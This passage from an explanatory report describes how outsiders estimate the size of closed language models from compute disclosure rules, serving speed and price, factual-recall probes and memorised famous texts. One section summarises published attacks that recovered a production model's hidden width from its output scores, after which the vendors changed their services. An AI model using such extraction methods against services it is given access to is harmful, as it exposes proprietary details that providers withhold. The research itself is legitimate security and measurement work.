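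Outsiders can't tell whether some large open models exceed the compute threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is only 3% below the threshold, and the two estimates for LongCat-2.0 fall on either side of it. The developers know the exact amounts, and the AI Office can ask for them, but neither has to make them public.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers that release such a model must publish a transparency report with its release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must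 also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The payments news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

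None of these laws, European or American, makes parameter counts public. The two state laws don't require developers to publish training compute either, although it determines which models they cover. A report that SB 53 requires implies that the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but developers also publish similar documents voluntarily, so readers can't always draw that conclusion. Even when they can, they learn little about the model's size, because a model could pass the threshold with 480 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens, or with 170 billion and 100 trillion.

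Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several of these companies, argues in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Parameter counts fit that description. OpenAI published them in a table in 2020. European regulators can now obtain such figures, but researchers and customers have to estimate them.

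## Estimating hidden sizes from speed and price

Customers of a closed model can see how fast it writes and what each token costs. Both depend on size, because a larger model takes longer to read from memory and occupies more chips. Outsiders can therefore estimate the model's parameter count from its speed and price, though the same speed and price usually fit a wide range of sizes.

### The speed limit for one user

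A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to move every parameter they use from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ total bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter).

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or 37 GB at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip reads at most 3.35 TB per second, so eight of them read at most 26.8 TB per second. Dividing 26,800 GB per second by 37 GB per token gives a maximum of about 720 tokens per second for one user.

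The same formula gives an upper limit on an unknown model's active parameter count. If a service writes 100 tokens per second on eight such chips, it can read at most 268 GB per token, or 268 billion active parameters at one byte each.

Real services run far below this ceiling. The full DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB and wouldn't fit in the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. The chips also have to exchange partial results several times in every layer. Ege Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled these delays for Epoch AI. With four exchanges per layer and about 11 microseconds to start each one, the exchanges in the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B take 3.5 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to read the parameters. That alone keeps the speed below 290 tokens per second. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges, so each model runs fastest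 on a certain number of chips. For DeepSeek-V3, Erdil's full model gives a maximum of 215 tokens per second.

### Why total parameters matter with many users

Serving one user at a time would be very expensive, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading parameters instead of calculating. Operators therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so the chips read each parameter once for all the requests that need it.

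In a dense model, all users need the same parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each user's next token may need different experts. If the router picks K of E experts and all are equally popular, the share of experts that at least one of b users needs is

1 − (1 − K/E)<sup>b</sup>.

The table applies this to a model with DeepSeek-V3's parameter counts that routes each token to 8 of 256 experts. The calculation assumes that the model runs on the same eight chips and that they have enough memory.

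| Users in the batch | Share of experts read | Data read per step | Ceiling per user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 GB | 720 |
| 10 | 27% | 195 GB | 138 |
| 32 | 64% | 434 GB | 62 |
| 100 | 96% | 644 GB | 42 |
| 250 | almost 100% | 671 GB | 40 |

With 100 users, the chips read nearly the whole model at every step, so the total parameter count determines the speed. The active count determines the amount of arithmetic, but even with 250 users, the arithmetic takes only about 1 millisecond of each 25-millisecond step.

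Arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights only in much larger batches. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the two times are equal when the batch is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. Pope used a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek's model and got 2,000 to 3,000 users. The published parameter counts give a ratio of 18, which would mean about 5,400 users.

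When a model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens at once, so arithmetic is the bottleneck and the number of active parameters matters most. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4, with the design SemiAnalysis reported, would cost as much to run as a dense model of 275 billion parameters when it reads a prompt, and as much as one of about 950 billion when it writes quickly. Epoch AI concluded that writing speed is probably a better guide to a model's total parameters than to its active ones.

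### Tests on models of known size

Erdil found that the speed of dense models is inversely proportional to the square root of their size, so size varies with the inverse square of speed. In 2024 the hosting company Fireworks served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150. Someone who knew only the smaller model's size would have estimated the larger one at 8 × (400 / 150)² ≈ 57 billion parameters, which is 19% too low. That is a good estimate, but this was an easy case because one company served both models and both have the same basic design.

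The rule fails badly when the design is unknown. The next table shows the speeds and costs that Erdil's full model predicts for a sensible commercial set-up on H100 chips rented at $2 an hour.

| Model | Total parameters | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (dense) | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
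| GPT-4 (reported design) | 1.8 trillion | 61 | $4.53 |

The cost per token is the chips' rent divided by the number of tokens they produce. For DeepSeek-V3, 54 chips rent for $108 an hour and serve 247 users at 116 tokens per second each. They produce 103 million tokens an hour, at roughly a dollar per million.

An outsider who assumed DeepSeek-V3 was a dense model and compared its speed with Llama 3 70B's would estimate that it had about 60 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the true total. The fourfold difference in cost would reveal the mistake, but customers see only the price they are charged.

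Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a similar theoretical model with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. The simple theory was too optimistic. To match the measurements, Epoch AI had to assume that the chips achieved only 30% of their advertised bandwidth and that each step had a fixed 5-millisecond delay.

These corrections greatly change a size estimate. Kimi K2.6, a later version of the same size, takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can in theory read that in 0.87 milliseconds. With Epoch AI's corrections, and ignoring the users' key-value caches, a step takes 0.87 / 0.3 + 5 ≈ 7.9 milliseconds, or about 127 steps per second. Someone who observed 127 tokens per second and assumed perfect hardware would conclude that the model had 9 trillion parameters.

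With the corrections, the calculation gives one trillion parameters, but Epoch AI had fitted the corrections to a model of the same size and design, so this is not an independent test. The result is also very sensitive to the corrections. At the same speed, a fixed delay of 4 milliseconds instead of 5 would imply 1.3 trillion parameters, and a delay of 6 milliseconds would imply about 650 billion.

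### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known estimates of this kind date from December 2024. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that the leading models had shrunk by almost a factor of ten since GPT-4. The argument rested on these speeds and prices:

| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 |
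| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. OpenAI would need a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size to serve it comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second and still make a profit at $10. Erdil therefore estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion total parameters, though this could be off by a factor of two.

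Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, so Erdil guessed that it had around 400 billion parameters. A very well-optimised service might barely have broken even running GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but Anthropic presumably charged well above cost, which suggests that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also maintained its speed on inputs of 100,000 tokens.

Erdil's later figures make both estimates look less certain. In Erdil's 2025 model, GPT-4 runs at 61 tokens per second and costs $4.53 per million tokens. Anthropic could therefore have sold a model as large as GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price and kept 70% of the revenue after paying for the chips. Likewise, a model like DeepSeek-V3 would match GPT-4o's speed at about a ninth of its price, so GPT-4o could have had three times as many parameters as Erdil estimated. Li's recall-based estimate for GPT-4o, reproduced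 in Thompson (2026), is about 720 billion parameters.

The general claim that models had shrunk is better supported because it doesn't depend on either figure. GPT-4o was much faster and cheaper than GPT-4, and smaller models could be better. The open models Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks.

Erdil gave four reasons for the change:

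- **Demand.** After ChatGPT's success, running models became a large part of developers' costs. That favoured smaller models trained for longer. Developers could also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably been made this way.
- **New scaling laws.** The 2022 Chinchilla results favoured smaller models and more text than the 2020 laws of Kaplan and colleagues.
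- **Reasoning.** A model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees has to write quickly and cheaply.
- **Synthetic data.** Developers began to spend compute on generating training text, which let them increase training compute without making the model larger.

### How the forecast turned out

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the move to the Chinchilla laws could happen only once, demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again, and better chips would make larger models affordable. He put the probability that most models of the next generation, expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4 at about 80%. He also gave a probability of about 60% that the largest models would grow by less than a factor of ten over the three years after that generation's release.

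Nobody outside the companies can properly check the first forecast, because the sizes of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 are secret. The best public evidence in its favour is Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from 2025. Thompson, a consultant who maintains a table of model sizes, estimates that GPT-5 also has 3 trillion. By contrast, the large open models of early 2025 were much smaller, with 400 billion parameters for Llama 4 Maverick and 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1. The forecast was probably right about the leading closed models, if GPT-4 really had 1.8 trillion parameters.

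The second forecast runs until about 2028 and is on course so far. Tenfold growth from Grok 3 would mean 30 trillion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and the largest model Musk has announced would have 10 trillion. Some developers still release much smaller flagships. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, from October 2026, has 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*.

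### How large the errors can be

The same model can run at different speeds depending on choices that the operator rarely discloses. The table gives the rough effect of each choice on speed and the error it would cause in a size estimate made with the inverse-square rule.

| Unknown | Effect on speed | Error in estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | About 25% per Nvidia generation, at equal cost | 1.6-fold |
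| Number format | About 25% for each halving of precision | 1.6-fold |
| Batch size | 2.5-fold in some paid fast modes | 6-fold |
| Drafting by a smaller model | 1.7-fold to 3-fold | 3-fold to 9-fold |

The first two effects are modest because fixed delays take up much of each step, and neither faster memory nor fewer bits per parameter shorten them. The number format matters more at low speeds, where reading parameters from memory takes most of the time. A model stored at 4 bits per parameter can then have twice as many parameters as one stored at 8 bits and run equally fast.

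Batch size matters more because it lets an operator trade cost for speed. Patel notes that some coding services offer a fast mode that writes 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price. Pope attributes the difference mainly to smaller batches, in which fewer users share the cost of reading the model. The fast mode would look like a model about a sixth of the size if judged by speed alone, but like a much larger one if judged by price.

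Drafting, which engineers call speculative decoding, lets a large model produce several tokens in one step. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass and keeps those up to the first mistake. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% per token in the Llama family. With five proposals per pass, this averages about three to four tokens each time the chips read the large model. In Erdil's model, drafting makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast at the same cost per token, while Epoch AI assumes a threefold gain for the best current methods. An outsider who overlooked a threefold gain for Kimi K2.6 would see 380 tokens per second, or 2.6 milliseconds per token. No model size would fit that speed, because the fixed delay alone is 5 milliseconds.

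The profit margin affects only the price, but it is the hardest unknown to estimate. Erdil found that companies competing to serve the Llama models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. A developer that is the only seller of a closed model can charge much more.

Speed also depends on a model's design. Under Epoch AI's formula for fast writing, a model that picks 8 of 256 experts can have about 40% more total parameters than one that picks 2 of 16 and run at the same speed. Attention also differs between companies' models. Epoch AI timed responses to long prompts in 2026 and found that the time grew faster than the prompt length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for Claude models. This suggests that Claude models rely much less on comparing every token with every other. Speeds on long inputs therefore can't show which company's model is larger.

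Even a perfect estimate of active parameters would leave the total uncertain. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists several large open models that use about 3% of their parameters for each token, whereas GPT-4 reportedly used 15%. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have about 3.3 trillion in total at 3% and 670 billion at 15%.

Several of these errors can occur together, and only some will cancel out. Erdil's factor of two for GPT-4o was therefore probably too narrow.

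### Estimates from price alone

*Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, June 2026) tries to estimate model size without data on speed or hardware. Using a database of about 276 models, it fits curves relating input price to parameter count where both were public. The correlation rose from 0.38 for 2024 models to 0.80 for 2026 models, but the fitted curve for 2026 explained only 58% of the variation.

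| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14–150 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 4–38 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10–530 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000–1 million trillion |

Premoli and colleagues reject the last figure themselves, because no other model was nearly as expensive and the price probably includes a premium. The other figures are hardly more believable. Thompson combines prices with benchmark scores, chip supply and other clues. He estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 5 trillion parameters, a ninth of the estimate from price alone.

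The method goes wrong because of its curves. In the 2026 fit, the estimated size grows with the square of the price, so a company that doubled its price would appear to have a model four times as large. In the 2025 fit, it grows roughly with the cube. GPT-5.2 is estimated to be almost seven times as large as GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.2 is cheaper, because the two estimates use different years' curves. The open models used to fit the curves were also mostly cheap and sold in a competitive market, so high margins on closed models inflate their estimated sizes.

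Input prices may not reflect the number of parameters a model uses to write. According to Raschka, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes an answer, out of at least 552 billion in total.

### Width revealed by a model's outputs

In 2024 two groups directly measured a closed model's width, the length of the vector that enters its output head, using the scores that the head gives to the tokens in the vocabulary. If the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Some services revealed enough about these scores for outsiders to count the independent ways and so find the width.

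Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found the widths of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), and of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then in wide use. On open models, where they could check the result, their estimate was within one of the true width in five of six cases.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true value to be 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measurement. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had about as many active parameters.

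Estimating a model's size from its width requires guessing the rest of its design. A standard layer with a width of 4,096 has about 0.2 billion parameters, so 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion and 80 layers about 16 billion. Width also doesn't show how many experts a model has, and Finlayson and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo's total could be much higher than 7 billion if it was a mixture-of-experts model.

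Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before they published. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make such measurements harder or more expensive.

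## Estimating hidden sizes from what models remember

OpenAI and Google could restrict access to the scores that revealed a model's width, but they can't stop customers from asking a model questions. If the number of facts a model can store depends on its total parameters, the number of obscure facts it can recall should indicate its size, regardless of its chips or price. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, built a test on this idea and published the first version in April 2026.

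For three years, Li had been asking new models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed, but the challenge names it gave were made up. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed nineteen challenges from the 2023 contest. Nobody can work out such names by reasoning, so a model that gives them must have stored them.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

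Li's test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. Six models of increasing strength set the tiers. A question goes into tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong. About 15% of the candidate questions were dropped because a weaker model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong, which usually means a question is ambiguous.

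| Tier | Weakest of the six models to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen3-32B | When was the Battle of Hastings? |
| 4 | Qwen3-235B | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
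| 7 | None | Which country is Tadekho Hill in? |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. Most of its candidates fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty it was asked for, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't memorized. The harder tiers therefore rely on Wikidata (557 questions) and on publication records of computer scientists (345). For a question about a scientist, the model being tested has to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming only the field earns half a point, since a model could guess a popular field. The other 97 questions were mostly written by hand.

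Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers, and the overall score is the average of the seven tier scores. Scores in the middle tiers are the most useful for estimating size. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 30 percentage points to the tier 4 score, but only 7 points to the tier 1 score and 2 points to the tier 7 score.

### From a score to a size

The estimate depends on how common the facts are in the training text. Larger models learn rarer facts, so a sample of rare facts shows how rare a fact can be before a model fails to learn it. The storage limit alone gives a lower bound too small to be useful. At about 9 bits each, 1,400 facts take up 12,600 bits, which roughly 6,300 parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

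To turn scores into sizes, Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. In the revised version of the paper, the line is

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log<sub>10</sub>(total parameters in billions).

A tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points to a model's score. A model's size can be estimated from its score by solving the formula for the parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.8%, so the estimated base-10 logarithm of its parameter count in billions is (0.688 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 2.8, which gives about 640 billion parameters. Its actual count is 671 billion.

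The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). As a stricter check, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the others and estimated the missing model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate, so its upper end is about ten times its lower end.

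Some errors were much larger. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion. Li also excluded some open models from the fit because they refused unusually many questions or later training had damaged them. Nobody can tell whether a closed model has either problem, so the errors for closed models may be larger than the interval suggests.

The method also assumes that all models learned from similar text. Li compared the results with outside data and concluded that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often that particular fact appears in text. Models could name 73% of the prominent institutions and places in the test but knew the founding year of only 47%, because most mentions of a famous bridge leave out when it opened. Citation counts and a related index explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised a computer scientist.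 Training on different text can therefore raise or lower a model's score without changing its size. This may be why the line overestimates GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, putting them at about three times their actual size.

### Total parameters predict recall better

In theory, recall should follow total parameters. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total parameters predicted the score better (R² = 0.67) than active parameters did (R² = 0.41).

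Pairs of models from the same family give more direct evidence. In each pair below, one model is dense and the other is a mixture of experts with a similar total parameter count.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 44.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 47.0% |
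| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 4 billion | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 54.8% |

Qwen3-32B leads Qwen3-30B-A3B by less than 2 points on recall, but would lead by about 16 if recall followed active parameters with the same slope. In the Qwen3.5 pair, the model with a ninth of the active parameters scores higher on recall, consistent with its larger total. All three gaps are within 1.5 points of those predicted from total parameters alone.

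The two Qwen3 models scored very differently on the long-input tests but were nearly equal in recall. This roughly matches the split between total and active parameters that the theory predicted, but one pair of models can't prove the theory.

### Ordinary benchmarks as measures of size

A special test would be unnecessary if existing benchmarks tracked size equally well, so Li collected developers' published scores on four of them. These include SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU.

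| Benchmark | Models compared | R² with size | R² of Li's test on the same models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 points |

The more a benchmark depends on reasoning, the less useful it is for estimating size. On GPQA Diamond, models of a given size improved by about 24 points a year. A high score may therefore come from a large model or a recent one, and size estimates that ignore release date will be too high for newer models.

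SimpleQA did almost as well as Li's test, but only ten models had published scores on it, and the best models are approaching full marks. The comparison also somewhat favours Li's test, because Li ran it on every model in the same way, while developers measured their own models' benchmark scores under varying conditions. Five of the models used to set the tiers were also used to fit the line, although removing each model in turn hardly changed the fit.

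### Recall at a fixed size over time

If the Densing Law applied to rare facts, models of a given size would gain as many points every 3.5 months as they would from doubling in size. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In this sample, a tenfold increase in size adds 14.9 points, so a doubling adds 14.9 × log<sub>10</sub>(2) ≈ 4.5 points. The law therefore predicts a gain of about 1.3 points a month, or 15 a year.

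The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This rules out the predicted rate but is compatible with either no improvement or slow improvement. At the upper end of the interval, a model would gain 4 points a year, as much as it would from having 1.8 times the parameters. When Li excluded the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.2 points a month and was close to statistically significant.

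Using active parameters in the formula would have hidden the result, because recall then appears to improve by 0.84 points a month. Newer models are more often mixtures of experts, which store many facts for each active parameter, so a change in design looks like progress over time.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The April version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 3.2 to 29 trillion. The figure spread quickly online. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan then reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems.

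The first was a hidden scoring rule. The April version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero in the hard tiers. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero.

This rule raises small models' scores most, because they tend to guess when they don't know. Gemma 3 12B answers about 6% of tier 7 correctly and 89% wrongly, so its tier score would be −83% without the floor. Over all seven tiers, Li's published rates give it an average of about −17% without the floor and 26% with it. GPT-5.5's average rises only from 66% to 74%. Raising the small models' scores makes the line flatter, so a high score corresponds to a much larger size, and the size estimates for the strongest models grow.

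The second problem was the questions themselves, about 9% of which Sturgeon and Chan flagged as ambiguous or wrong. Most of the flagged questions were hard ones. A quarter of the questions about scientists used a name that at least two researchers shared. Other questions had no single right answer. For instance, there is evidence of teaching at the University of Oxford from 1096, but its royal charter dates from 1248.

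Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan warned against treating this as the true size. They saw the drop as evidence that the estimates depend too much on choices in the method.

Li largely agreed in a public reply, saying that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. When Li tried other combinations of penalty, floor and reference models, the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

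The revised paper drops the penalty. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, so no tier's score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. The revision also removes 89 ambiguous questions.

| Analysis | Wrong answers | Floor at zero | Questions | GPT-5.5 | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, April | −1 | Yes | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan | −1 | No | 1,269 | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion |
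| Li, revised | 0 | No effect | 1,311 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

The three intervals overlap from 3.2 to 8.3 trillion parameters, but this range is no better an estimate than any one of them, because the analyses use nearly the same answers and have the same weaknesses.

Li and the critics both found that recall rises steadily with the logarithm of size, that it has not clearly improved over time at a fixed size, and that total parameters predict it better than active ones. Sturgeon and Chan thought the R² values exaggerated the advantage of total parameters, because most of the mixture-of-experts models have similar active counts, between about 10 and 40 billion. The typical error in predicting size was only 13% larger with active parameters. This objection does not apply to the matched pairs, whose active counts differ by a factor of about eight or more.

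### What the revision leaves open

Li drops the penalty mainly because an author could adjust it to get a desired answer. The choice of penalty, including having none, still affects the estimates. The next table shows the revised paper's estimates with different penalties. The floor is in place wherever there is a penalty.

| Penalty | R² | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
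|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.3 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| −0.25 | 0.94 | 4.6 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 0.76 trillion |
| −1 | 0.93 | 5.7 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| −2 | 0.92 | 5.4 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1 looks four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one point they look equal, and with two points Opus looks larger. GPT-4.1 guesses freely and Opus 4.7 often declines to answer, so the penalty affects them in opposite ways. The fit to open models is almost equally good with all of these penalties, so it can't show which one is right.

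The line also rests on few models at the largest sizes. The only reference models with a trillion parameters or more are DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 series. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, could now extend the range. The line predicts a score of about 79% for it, but anything from 71% to 87% would be within the method's usual error, so a proper test would need several models of about that size.

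Li's estimates can be roughly checked against other figures for a few closed models. Musk's statements imply about 3 trillion parameters for the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, while Li's estimates are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion. For GPT-4, the line gives about 620 billion, with a range up to 2.0 trillion, while the unconfirmed figure is 1.8 trillion. These estimates are too low if the other figures are right, but they are within the stated error. For GPT-4o, the revised line gives about 390 billion parameters, down from 720 billion in the April version and much closer to the 200 billion that Erdil estimated from speed and price.

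The revised paper's figures also warrant some caution, because a coding agent again did most of the work under Li's direction and the abstract still reports results from the earlier fit.

### Refusals and the shrinking Claude Opus

Successive versions of Claude Opus show how refusals can distort an estimate. The table uses Li's results from runs without reasoning. The last column is mostly refusals, but it also includes half points lost on questions about scientists.

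| Version | Overall score | Estimated parameters | Tier 5: right | Tier 5: wrong | Tier 5: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion | 72% | 9% | 19% |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 41% | 4% | 55% |

If the estimates are taken literally, Opus shrank by more than 80% in two releases. Li attributes the fall to refusals and treats the estimates as lower bounds. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a smaller model that has memorised fewer facts and can detect when it lacks an answer. In either case, the model would decline more questions and still be right about nine times in ten when it answered.

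DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a clearer case because its size is known to be 1.6 trillion parameters. Without reasoning, it answered 34% of the tier 5 questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Its score implied 181 billion parameters, about a ninth of its true size. With reasoning, it got 84% right, which helped raise the estimate to 2.2 trillion. Declining to answer can therefore hide most of what a model knows and make the size estimate far too low.

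Reasoning usually makes less difference than this. Across 30 models that Li tested with and without it, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, and some scores fell. It had no effect in tier 7, which makes sense if reasoning helps a model retrieve facts but can't supply facts it never stored.

The estimates are also unreliable as lower bounds. Although refusals make a model look too small, other factors can make it look far too large, as the fivefold overestimate for DeepSeek V4 Flash shows.

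### Shared mistakes

Wrong answers can also show whether two models are related. Li took the questions in tiers 5 and 6 that both models got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies almost never did, with a median of 0%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, which suggests that they share their parameters. If so, they are the same size, and any difference between their size estimates is error. The estimates are close, at roughly 1.8 and 2.1 trillion parameters.

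Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave different wrong answers to all 15 questions that both got wrong. Opus 4.7 may therefore be a newly trained model, possibly of a different size. Fifteen questions are too few to settle this, but the mismatch is a reason not to attribute the whole decline in the Opus estimates to refusals.

### Guessing the next word of famous books

A second method avoids questions that a model might decline to answer. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, and asked for the next word. Almost every large collection of training text contains these works, often many times, so differences in how well models remember them should come mainly from size.

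The test works as follows:

1. For each text, it draws 100 fragments at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. Each model gets every fragment with five different wordings of the instruction, and one correct reply is enough.
2. It repeats this with four recent, little-known texts to measure how well the model predicts words it probably hasn't memorised.
3. The accuracy for each text and length, with and without this baseline subtracted, gives 444 numbers per model.
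4. A statistical method called principal component analysis combines them into one weighted average, z, chosen to differ as much as possible between models.
5. A curve fitted to models of known size converts z into a parameter count.

Nikolić fitted the curve to 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters and got

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e<sup>0.62z</sup>.

Each extra unit of z means 86% more parameters. The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, all 19 estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size.

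The method also compares models in pairs. It averages the difference in accuracy for each text, then reverses the signs of these differences in every possible way to calculate how often chance alone would produce such a large total. About 91% of its findings that one dense model was larger than another were correct.

For two of the dense models, Nikolić's curve gives better size estimates than Li's line, which is based on factual questions. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 both have 405 billion parameters, but Li's line estimates 22 and 58 billion respectively because they decline most of the harder questions. Nikolić's curve puts both within a factor of two of the true size.

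The method only works on models that can answer without reasoning, because a model that reasons might work out the word instead of remembering it. So Nikolić couldn't test OpenAI's o-series or Google's Gemini Pro models. The method also fails if a developer has trained a model not to reproduce books.

### Lower bounds for mixture-of-experts models

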